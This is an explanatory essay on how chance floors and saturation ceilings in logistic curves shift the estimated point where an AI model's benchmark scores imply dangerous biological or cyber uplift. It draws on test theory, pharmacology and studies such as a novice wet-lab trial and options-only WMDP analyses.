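# Chance Floors and Saturation Ceilings in Curves from Benchmark Scores to Harm

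## What a benchmark-to-harm curve is

A benchmark-to-harm curve is a fitted relation that turns an AI model's benchmark results into an estimate of harm, or of the help the model gives to someone trying to cause harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Running one on a new model costs much less than measuring harm, which researchers can do only indirectly. For example, they might give some novices an AI model and others only a search engine, set both groups the same task, and count how many in each group finish. The difference between the groups is the model's uplift, meaning the improvement in a person's performance from using AI, compared with doing the same task without it. The curve is fitted to a handful of such measurements and the benchmark scores of the models involved. Evaluators then use it to estimate the harm or uplift from a newer model that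 has benchmark scores but has not been tested in a trial.

The curve is usually shaped like a stretched S, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The heights of the two flat parts are its asymptotes, also called its floor and ceiling.

### Few trials, many scores

An anchor study is a costly, realistic measurement that fixes one point on the curve. The largest public one for laboratory biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety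 classifiers switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. The tasks were far harder than Hong and colleagues had expected when they planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval that also includes no effect.

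That is eight weeks of laboratory time for one imprecise point, and most anchors are less precise. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) tabulated nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. Four had no stated sample size, and the largest stated sample was 100 participants. A more recent trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), had 20. Beam's developers compared how much the new model helped novices with how much an existing model, Kimi K3, did. They used the result as one input to a release decision, but warned that single submissions could shift a group's average substantially.

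Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large human study can take months while frontier models advance from week to week, and they propose regressing uplift on benchmark scores to fill the gap. Where there are no trials, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, draw the curve through experts' estimates instead. A benchmark that stands in for a dangerous real task in this way is a proxy benchmark. Some proxies are closer to the real task than others. *BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice tests of what a model knows from applied tests on research-like tasks, with studies of real human performance closer to the real task than either.

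### Arguing from a low score

If a model scores low enough to sit at the bottom of the curve, its developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, whatever safeguards surround it. This is an inability argument, one kind of safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). In the standard structure in *Safety Cases* (2024), a red team, whose members play the attacker, lists the plans by which people or the AI itself could cause unacceptable outcomes. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a model unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. The developer trains the model on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses the same steps for hacking and adds that the developer must explain why the evaluation is sufficient evidence of inability.

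OpenAI's release process includes something close to this. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), every covered model goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations", each with an "indicative threshold" that the company sets beforehand. Such a threshold is a benchmark-to-harm curve reduced to a single point, because it ties one score to a judgment about how dangerous the model is. If the model stays below the thresholds, an internal safety group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. More expensive "Deep Dives", such as wet-lab studies, supply evidence to validate the automated tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that testing has to keep up with models that now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported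 a rewrite of the framework in August 2026.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, and that these would stop working as models crossed successive capability thresholds. This has happened at OpenAI in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company judged that Astra meets the framework's Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Once a model crosses such a threshold, its developer has to argue from safeguards, and until then the developer needs to know how close the model is to crossing it.

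### The four-parameter logistic

The S shape comes from the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1, never reaching either. It gives 0.02 at z = −4, 0.12 at z = −2, 0.5 at z = 0, 0.88 at z = 2 and 0.98 at z = 4, with all but the middle value rounded.

Let x be a model's capability, on some scale where higher means more able. Four parameters then fit the S to a particular test:

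- The midpoint b slides the curve left or right. σ(x − b) equals 0.5 where x = b, so a harder test has a larger b.
- The slope a sets how abruptly the curve climbs: σ(a(x − b)).
- The floor c lifts the left-hand end. On questions with four options and one right answer, uniform random guessing scores 0.25, so a natural choice is c = 0.25.
- The ceiling d lowers the right-hand end. If one answer in twenty in the key is wrong, a perfect model that never matches those errors scores 0.95.

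Together they give the four-parameter logistic:

y = c + (d − c)·σ(a(x − b))

The table adds them one at a time.

| x | σ(x) | b = 1 | and a = 2 | and c = 0.25 | and d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.339 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.937 |
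| 4 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.948 |

At the midpoint, the finished curve is no longer at 0.5 but at 0.60, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The last two columns agree to three decimals at x = −1 but differ by five points at x = 4, so weak models' scores carry almost no information about the ceiling. For the same reason, strong models' scores carry almost none about the floor.

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example with c = 0.25. The audited model answered 85.2% of 1,273 four-option biology questions correctly, which the paper converts to a chance-adjusted score of (0.852 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.80. The conversion removes the chance floor and assumes a ceiling of 1.

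Three fields arrived at this curve. In test theory, which models how people answer exam questions, x is the examinee's ability and b is the question's difficulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applies the curve to AI models, using the same letters as here. It credits the two-parameter version to Birnbaum in 1968 and the added floor and ceiling to Barton and Lord in 1981. Test theorists call the floor, c, the pseudo-guessing parameter, and they use the ceiling, d, to allow for lapses such as inattention, as *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) explains. Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model, and also setting c = 0 gives the two-parameter model, as *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (2017) sets out. For a single question, the two-parameter model is ordinary logistic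 regression, as *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023) points out. So an analyst who runs a plain logistic regression on test results has fixed the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1, perhaps without noticing.

The logistic curve borrowed from test theory describes a single question, while a benchmark score averages over hundreds. The average of many logistic curves with different midpoints is not logistic. Its floor and ceiling are exactly the averages of the questions' floors and ceilings, but between them the curve is only approximately logistic.

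Perception researchers plot how often an observer detects a stimulus against its strength. Their curves also need a floor for guessing and a ceiling for lapses, which are errors unrelated to the stimulus's strength. Pharmacologists plot response against dose. The software described in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* also uses c and d for the lower and upper limits, but its b is the steepness and its e is the dose that produces half the effect. In *Robust dose-response curve estimation applied to high content screening data analysis*, the floor is the biological activity without any compound, rather than a result of guessing, and the ceiling is the level at which activity saturates at high concentrations.

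### Two curves, four asymptotes

Those two meanings of the floor belong to two different curves, which discussions of AI risk often run together. One relates benchmark score to capability:

s = cₛ + (dₛ − cₛ)·σ(aₛ(x − bₛ))

The other relates harm to capability:

h = cₕ + (dₕ − cₕ)·σ(aₕ(x − bₕ))

As in an exam, guessing sets the floor of the score curve, and faulty questions or slips set its ceiling. The harm curve resembles a dose-response experiment. Its floor is what people manage without AI. Hong and colleagues' internet-only group gives one estimate of this floor, 6.6%. The ceiling is the level at which something other than the AI limits what people can do.

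A harm curve is also specific to one kind of user and one task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states would gain different amounts from the same model, and that uplift figures from written tests should not be compared directly with those from laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse differ in their definitions of a non-expert, their baselines and their decision rules. Three anchor studies may therefore be points on three different curves.

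The harm threshold, τ, is the level of harm or help that triggers a decision such as adding safeguards. Companies mostly state it in words, as when OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, but a curve requires a number. Vaccaro and colleagues give a five-fold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, which would put τ at about 33% on a baseline of 6.6%. The threshold crossing, x*, is the capability at which the fitted harm curve reaches τ. It exists only if τ lies between the curve's floor and ceiling.

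Nobody observes x directly. Evaluators infer it from results on many tests or use a stand-in such as training compute. OpenAI has lately suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a shared scale, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The shortcut is to relate harm to score and leave x out, which amounts to solving the score curve for x and putting the answer into the harm curve. Write R for the score's distance above its floor divided by its distance below its ceiling:

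R = (s − cₛ)/(dₛ − s) = e^(aₛ(x − bₛ))

Substituting this into the harm curve gives

h = cₕ + (dₕ − cₕ)·Rᵏ/(Rᵏ + K)

where k = aₕ/aₛ and K = e^(aₕ(bₕ − bₛ)). All four asymptotes are in that line. The harm curve's pair sets the range within which h can move. The score curve's pair sits inside R and stretches the score axis, most of all near its ends.

An example using the finished score curve from the table and an invented harm curve (slope 2, midpoint 2, floor 0.05, ceiling 0.65) shows the stretching. When a model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.64, estimated harm rises from 0.12 to 0.14. When the score rises from 0.90 to 0.94, estimated harm rises from 0.43 to 0.59. The second increase in harm is ten times as large for the same four-point gain in score, because near the ceiling a small gain in score requires a large gain in capability. An evaluator who assumed a benchmark ceiling of 1 and left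 the other parameters unchanged would convert the score of 0.90 into a harm of 0.33 instead of 0.43.

The limits are rarely observed. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet novices with access to such models completed the core sequence no more often than novices without. This result fits a harm curve whose midpoint is well to the right of the benchmark's, so that the rise will come with later models. It also fits a harm curve with a low ceiling, because hands-on skill limits novices however good the advice. A single anchor on the flat left-hand part cannot distinguish the two curves, which imply very different crossings. Measuring the harm ceiling directly would require a trial with a model far stronger than any that needs a decision today. In the best public trial, the estimate of the harm floor is based on five successes. The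 benchmark's floor can be calculated only if weak models guess at random, and its ceiling only if somebody has checked the answer key and knows how often a strong model misses questions it could answer. Whoever draws the curve must therefore assume these four numbers or estimate them from data that are mostly far from the limits.

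## How the two asymptotes set the threshold crossing

Solving the curve for x shows how far a wrong floor or ceiling shifts the estimated crossing. At the crossing, the height of the curve is τ:

τ = c + (d − c)·σ(a(x* − b))

Subtracting c and dividing by d − c leaves σ(a(x* − b)) = (τ − c)/(d − c). Call this fraction p. It is the threshold's position on the way from the floor (p = 0) to the ceiling (p = 1). The inverse of the logistic function is ln[p/(1 − p)], and 1 − p equals (d − τ)/(d − c), so d − c cancels:

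x* = b + (1/a)·ln[(τ − c)/(d − τ)]

The asymptotes affect the crossing only through two distances, from the floor up to the threshold and from the threshold up to the ceiling. If the distances are equal, the logarithm is zero and the crossing is at the midpoint b.

Only positive numbers have logarithms, so x* exists only if τ lies strictly between the floor c and the ceiling d. If τ is at or below the floor, even the weakest model exceeds the threshold. If τ is at or above the ceiling, no model reaches it, however capable. A program that returns a missing value in both cases does not distinguish between them.

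### One example, many curves

Suppose two models determine the score curve. The first has capability x = 0 and scores 0.40, and the second has x = 1 and scores 0.55. Suppose also that an anchor study has tied the harm threshold τ to a score of 0.80. If the two models came out a year apart and capability keeps growing at the same pace, one unit of x corresponds to one year.

Once an analyst has chosen c and d, two points are just enough to determine a and b. Write L(y) for ln[(y − c)/(d − y)]. Rearranging the curve gives L(y) = a(x − b), which is a straight line in x, so the two anchors give

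a = L(0.55) − L(0.40) and x* = [L(τ) − L(0.40)]/[L(0.55) − L(0.40)]

With c = 0 and d = 1, L(0.40) is −0.405, L(0.55) is 0.201 and L(0.80) is 1.386. The slope is 0.606, and the crossing is (1.386 + 0.405)/0.606, or 2.96. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other asymptotes. Its last column, for a threshold of 0.475, is used later.

| Floor c | Ceiling d | Slope a | Midpoint b | Score at b | Crossing of 0.80 | Crossing of 0.475 |
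|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.500 | 2.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 0.625 | 2.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.600 | 2.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.575 | 2.77 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.535 | 3.83 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.525 | none | 0.53 |

The curve in every row passes exactly through both anchors, so the fit to the data gives no reason to prefer one over another. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.25 brings the crossing forward by about six months. With the floor at 0.25, lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.95 delays the crossing by about six weeks, and lowering it to 0.90 delays it by about four months. At a ceiling of 0.82 the delay is nearly seventeen months, and at 0.80 the curve never crosses the threshold.

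The ceiling affects the crossing unevenly because the formula takes the logarithm of d − τ, the gap between the ceiling and the threshold. Lowering a distant ceiling by five points barely moves the crossing, but once the ceiling is close to the threshold, each halving of the gap adds more than half a unit. A ceiling of 0.81 gives a crossing of 4.36, and a ceiling of 0.801 gives 6.28. Nobody knows a benchmark's ceiling to a tenth of a point, so the formula's estimate is unusable when the threshold is this close to the ceiling.

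The crossing is also sensitive to the anchor scores. With c = 0 and d = 1, it would be 2.61 if the second model had scored 0.57 instead of 0.55, and 3.41 if it had scored 0.53. An error of two or three points in one anchor therefore matters about as much as the choice between a floor of 0 and a floor of 0.25. More test questions would reduce the error in the anchor but not the error from fixing the floor at the wrong value.

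### Why the partial derivatives mislead

The obvious way to measure sensitivity is to differentiate the crossing formula with respect to each asymptote, holding a and b fixed:

∂x*/∂c = −1/(a(τ − c))

∂x*/∂d = −1/(a(d − τ))

Both derivatives are negative because raising either asymptote lifts the whole curve, so it reaches the threshold at a lower benchmark score. The derivative with respect to the ceiling also grows without limit in magnitude as the ceiling approaches the threshold, which matches the table.

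But these formulas describe a curve that no longer passes through the anchors. In the row with c = 0.25 and d = 1, the derivative of the crossing with respect to d is −1/(0.98 × 0.20), or about −5.1. With a and b frozen, lowering the ceiling to 0.90 puts the crossing at 3.15, against 2.77 in the table, and lowering it to 0.82 puts the crossing at 4.79, against 3.83. Freezing a and b roughly doubles the true shift because it also lowers the predicted scores of the two models whose scores are known. Refitting the curve to these anchors makes it steeper and moves its midpoint to the left, and both changes move the crossing back to the left.

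The same compensation appears in perception research. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger simulated observers with known slopes, midpoints, guessing rates and lapse rates, and tried to recover those values from the simulated answers. When an observer lapsed on 10% of trials, their method, which expected few lapses, set the ceiling too high, which made the fitted slope too shallow and put the midpoint too far to the right. They explain that the fit then counts errors caused by inattention as weak perception. In the table, raising the ceiling from 0.95 to 1 likewise reduces a from 1.01 to 0.98 and increases b from 1.28 to 1.41.

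For the two-anchor example, differentiating the refitted crossing gives the correct sensitivity:

dx*/dd = (1/a)·[−1/(d − τ) + (1 − x*)/(d − 0.40) + x*/(d − 0.55)]

The first term is the old partial derivative, and the other two come from forcing the curve back through the anchors. At c = 0.25 and d = 1 the total is −2.0 instead of −5.1. For the floor, each distance below the ceiling becomes a distance above the floor:

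dx*/dc = (1/a)·[−1/(τ − c) + (1 − x*)/(0.40 − c) + x*/(0.55 − c)]

At c = 0 and d = 1, this gives −1.3, while the partial derivative gives −2.1. The partial derivative has the right sign here but the wrong sign when the threshold lies between the anchors.

### Between the anchors and beyond them

At a threshold of 0.475, halfway between the two anchor scores, raising the floor from 0 to 0.25 with d = 1 moves the crossing only from 0.50 to 0.55. This shift is about a tenth of the one at τ = 0.80 and in the opposite direction, so the higher floor now delays the crossing. Freezing a and b would have moved the crossing from 0.50 to −0.73, so even the weaker model, which scored 0.40, would count as past the 0.475 threshold.

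The direction reverses because the two curves cross at both anchors. With a floor of 0.25, the anchors are lower on the S-curve, where its slope is still increasing. The curve is therefore below the zero-floor curve between the anchors and above it outside them. At x = 0.5 its height is 0.467, compared with 0.474 for the zero-floor curve, and at x = 2 it is 0.73, compared with 0.69.

Any continuous, rising curve through both anchors must reach 0.475 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1, whatever its floor, ceiling or shape. The choice of asymptotes can therefore move that crossing only within this interval. Above the stronger anchor, the curve could cross 0.80 anywhere after x = 1 or never, and whether and where it does depends heavily on the assumed asymptotes.

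Testing one more model may not show which curve is right. At x = 2, the curve with c = 0 and d = 1 predicts a score of 0.691, and the curve with c = 0.25 and d = 0.82 predicts 0.692. That difference is too small to detect with a benchmark of ordinary size, but the curves cross the threshold at x = 2.96 and x = 3.83, more than ten months apart.

Drug researchers face the same problem when they estimate an IC50, the concentration of a drug that halves a response. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a guide for drug-discovery laboratories, gives examples in which the tested concentrations do not reach one end of the curve. Fixing the missing limit at its theoretical value more than doubled the estimated IC50. In another example, the data defined the top of the curve, and fixing it made no material difference. The manual recommends testing at least one concentration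 on each side of any IC50 that a laboratory reports. Otherwise, the laboratory should give only a bound, such as "above the highest concentration tested", or flag the value as extrapolated.

*Quantification of sensitivity and resistance of breast cancer cell lines* (Hafner, Heiser and colleagues, 2017) allows some extrapolation. It measures potency as the concentration at which a growth score falls to 0.5. It records this concentration as infinite if the fitted curve levels off above 0.5, or if the curve crosses 0.5 at more than about 3.2 times the highest concentration tested. The rule prevents wild extrapolation, but it gives the same entry to a drug that never brings the score down to 0.5 and a drug tested at too low a dose. The manual's "above the highest tested" is a better model for a harm threshold, where this confusion would be serious because readers would take an infinite crossing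 as proof of safety even when the tests had not gone far enough to show it.

An estimate that puts the crossing too late gives false reassurance. When the threshold lies beyond the stronger anchor, setting either the floor or the ceiling too low has this effect. The worst case is a ceiling set at or below τ, because the estimate then shows no crossing even though one exists. Setting the ceiling too high puts the crossing too early. Ordinary logistic regression fixes the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1, so on a four-option test it can set the floor too low and the ceiling too high. If the true values are 0.25 and 1, it puts the crossing at 2.96 instead of 2.44. If they are 0.25 and 0.87, the two errors happen to nearly cancel, and the estimate is within about 0.02 units of the true crossing.

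Setting the ceiling too high can cause false alarms when an evaluator forecasts scores, but it can cause false reassurance when the evaluator uses the curve to estimate a model's capability from its score. If a model scores 0.80, an assumed ceiling of 1 gives a capability estimate of 2.44, but if the true ceiling is 0.90, its capability is 2.77. This error does no harm if the danger threshold is a score of 0.80, because the model has reached that score either way. But if other evidence puts the threshold at a capability of 2.6, the evaluator will clear a model that has already passed it.

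### Absolute and relative thresholds

So far τ has been a stated level, the same for every curve. That is an absolute threshold. A relative threshold is instead a stated fraction p of the way from the floor to the ceiling, most often half. Its height is c + p(d − c), and putting this into the crossing formula removes both asymptotes:

x = b + (1/a)·ln[p/(1 − p)]

A relative threshold always has a crossing, which is at b when p = ½. Changing the asymptotes moves this crossing only through the refitted a and b. In the table, lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.82 moves the halfway point earlier, from 1.41 to 0.91, but moves the crossing of the absolute threshold of 0.80 later, from 2.44 to 3.83. With a ceiling of 0.80, the halfway point is at 0.84 and the curve never reaches the absolute threshold.

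Pharmacologists use both definitions, often under the same name. The EC50 is the concentration that produces half of an effect, and the IC50 is its counterpart for inhibition. *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation* (Sebaugh, 2011) defines the relative version as the concentration at the midpoint between the fitted plateaus. The absolute version is the concentration at which the response reaches 50% on a scale set by control samples. *A design approach for bitopic kinase inhibitors* (2026) uses "IC50" only for the absolute version and "EC50" only for the relative one.

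The choice between relative and absolute IC50 can change how two drugs compare. In *The Estimation of Absolute IC50 and Its 95% Confidence Interval*, Liu (2016) simulated data for two drugs that inhibit cancer cells. At high enough concentrations, the first inhibits all of the cells, while the second levels off at about 69%. Both reach half of their own maximum at about 90 nanomolar, so they are equally potent by the relative measure. But to inhibit 50% of the cells, the second drug needs about 310 nanomolar, more than three times as much as the first. When Liu fixed the curve's limits at 0% and 100%, the estimate for the second drug rose to about 600 nanomolar, while the estimate for the first hardly changed.

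Liu's second drug shows that interpolation can also go wrong. The simulated doses lay on both sides of the 50% level, but assuming the wrong ceiling still doubled the estimate. The curve with fixed limits could not level off at 69% as the data did, and fitting it to that plateau also pulled it away from the points near 50%. Having data on both sides of the threshold protects an estimate only if the fitted curve passes close to those points, as it does by construction in the two-anchor example.

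Many pharmacologists prefer the relative version. *IC50 can be ambiguous*, a page from the curve-fitting software maker GraphPad, objects that the absolute IC50 does not measure potency and is undefined for a drug that only lowers the response to 60%. *Data Standardization for Results Management* (Campbell, Dymshitz and colleagues, 2012) discourages using the absolute IC50 for antagonists, drugs that block a receptor's response, because a partial antagonist can produce a complete curve without exceeding 50% inhibition. These are good reasons when the aim is to learn how a drug acts on its target, but they carry less weight when the aim is to find the dose that achieves a required result. If a treatment must stop 90% of a virus, knowing the concentration that achieves half of a weak drug's best effect does not help the patient. *Quantifying Absolute Neutralization Titers against SARS-CoV-2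 by a Standardized Virus Neutralization Assay* accordingly treats blood samples with low plateaus as unable to reach absolute levels such as 90% or 99%.

Decisions about AI harm are of this second kind. Anthropic turned on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the company's next threshold for chemical and biological weapons as whether a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. Both thresholds are defined by what people could do with the model's help, not as half of the most that any model could do. Benchmark comparisons can be absolute too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the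 risk* reports that expert virologists average 22.1% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and that level does not depend on the test's ceiling. However, it is a level of human skill, and only an anchor study could link it to a level of harm.

A harm threshold set relative to each curve's floor and ceiling would give perverse results. For example, suppose 6.6% of novices succeed at each of two tasks without AI. On the first, practical obstacles cap success at 10% even with perfect advice, while on the second, success can rise to 90%. A rule that triggered safeguards halfway up each curve would trigger them at 8.3% success on the first task and 48.3% on the second, as if the two were equally alarming. With an absolute threshold of 33%, success never reaches the threshold on the first task and reaches it before the halfway point on the second.

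*Dose-Response Analysis Using R* also considers absolute doses "usually more relevant" when each trial either succeeds or fails, because the natural scale runs from 0 to 1 and the fitted limits may not be 0 and 1. Errors in those limits then affect the estimated dose. The software that the paper describes ignored uncertainty about the fitted limits when calculating absolute doses, so its stated margins of error could be too narrow.

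Sebaugh also sets different data requirements for relative and absolute estimates. A relative estimate needs at least two tested concentrations beyond each bend of the curve, where it flattens towards its plateaus. An absolute estimate needs at least two concentrations with a predicted response below 50% and two with a predicted response above it. It does not require observed plateaus, as long as there are data on both sides of the threshold. In the two-anchor example both models score below 0.80, so the example does not meet the absolute requirement, and the assumed asymptotes have to replace the missing data.

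Some harm thresholds are multiples of a baseline, like the five-fold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. Such a threshold becomes a fixed level once someone has measured the baseline, but the floor then enters the calculation twice. If τ = 5c, the crossing formula becomes

x* = b + (1/a)·ln[4c/(d − 5c)]

When the threshold is a multiple of the baseline and a and b are fixed, a higher floor delays the crossing because it raises the threshold faster than it raises the curve. Overestimating the baseline therefore makes the predicted crossing too late, whereas with a fixed threshold, underestimating it has that effect. If the estimated baseline is 20% or more, a five-fold increase would require a success rate of at least 100%, which the curve cannot reach, so the rule can never trigger.

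## The lower asymptote: guessing and partial credit

The simplest value for a benchmark's floor is its chance rate, the score from uniform random guessing, which is 1/k on questions with k options and one right answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is

s = p + (1 − p)/k

and solving for p gives the usual correction for guessing:

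p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

Insect researchers use the same algebra. Some insects in an insecticide trial die of natural causes, and in 1925 W. S. Abbott published a formula that corrects for those deaths. If 20% of the untreated insects and 60% of the treated ones die, the poison killed half of the insects that would otherwise have lived, since (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.5. Natural mortality takes the place of 1/k. Abbott's formula assumes that the poison and the natural causes act independently. The exam version assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random among all the options, which fails for a model that can rule out two of four options and then guesses right half the time.

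Because the correction only rescales scores, fitting a zero-floor curve to corrected scores gives the same crossing as fitting a curve with a floor of 1/k to raw scores, as long as the analyst also corrects the threshold. In the two-anchor example, with four options and a ceiling of 1, the threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.73 and the crossing stays at 2.44. An analyst who corrects the models' scores but leaves the threshold at 0.80 gets 2.83, which is more than four months too late.

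In some benchmarks, the number of options, k, varies between questions. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* used a version of LAB-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology research skills, with 2 to 10 options per question, so it calculated chance separately for each question. On the subtask where the audited model did worst, chance was 21.3% and the model scored 36.6%, or 0.195 after correcting for chance. A flat chance rate of 25% would have given 0.155. Other analyses leave out the chance floor. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits a two-parameter curve, whose floor is 0, to MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects.

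### Answering without the question

The effective floor is the score that a system without the tested skill gets. It is higher than 1/k, the chance score on questions with k options, when some answers can be worked out from the options alone. If a model can answer a share q of the questions this way and guesses on the others, the floor is q + (1 − q)/k. With q = 0.2 and k = 4, it is 0.40.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". This inability argument depends on what score a model without that knowledge would get.

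In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three language models only the answer options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, about twice the chance rate. Choosing the longest option scored 46%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its reported training data end three months before WMDP came out.

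Putting the three scores into the formula gives q = 0.40, 0.35 and 0.33. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, 31.8% of the total. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20 questions (one in 64), so luck explains few of the 405.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test, but its floor may still be above 25%. By subtraction, Llama 3.3 had correctly answered about 291 of the 868 (34%) without seeing the questions. The other two models had correctly answered 29% and 27%.

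A model trained to exploit the options can do better still. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. The last column of the table gives the value of q that solves the formula.

| Test | Options | Chance rate | Score from options alone | Implied q |
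|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. The extra options cut the chance rate from 0.25 to 0.10, but the options-only score rose slightly. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell apart from the right answer. Adding options can therefore make the chance rate a worse estimate of the floor.

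These scores show how much information the options contain, but a given model may use less of it. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers hid the question. A model that can see the question may also ignore the cues.

Some options-only success is also legitimate. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might use a shallow cue and choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer accordingly. To separate the two cases, the toolkit prompts models to reason from the options and guess the question, and another model then judges whether the guess matches the original. The distinction matters for WMDP because a model that knows virology can sometimes recognise the only true statement among four.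 Its success then reflects the knowledge the test is meant to measure, so counting it towards the floor would set the floor too high.

The floor also depends on the model. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) prompted models with only the answer options and found that they significantly beat always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and that larger models tended to do better. The four-parameter logistic sets the floor with a single constant c, so if the true floor rises with general ability, some of that rise will appear in the fitted curve as progress in the tested skill.

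### Scores below chance

Wrong options can also pull the floor below 1/k, because test writers make them plausible. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, modelled how 189 language models spread their preferences over every option in 31,554 questions. In one question, the right answer is the Sun, but models with partial knowledge are drawn to Saturn. Suppose weak models always choose such a wrong option on a share m of the questions and guess on the rest. Their expected score is (1 − m)/k, or 0.20 for m = 0.2 and k = 4. A model that knew nothing would still score 0.25 on average, so the score would first fall and then rise as capability grows. The four-parameter logistic only rises, so it cannot fit that shape.

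Favouring one answer position distorts the chance floor less. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions where the audited model was least sure, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was right on only 21.8% of them. But a model that always chose the first option would score 26.6% on the whole cybersecurity test, because that is the share of questions whose right answer is listed first. Position bias therefore moves the floor only to the extent that right answers are unevenly distributed across positions.

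Refusals lower the whole curve when they are scored as wrong. If a model refuses a share r of the questions regardless of their difficulty, its expected score is (1 − r) times what it would otherwise be. A refusal rate of 40% lowers the floor of a four-option test from 0.25 to 0.15 and its ceiling from 1 to 0.60. Answers that the scoring program cannot read have the same effect. On a multiple-choice test, a score well below chance suggests a problem of this kind. On a test with written answers, the floor may already be near zero, so a low score does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that knows nothing.

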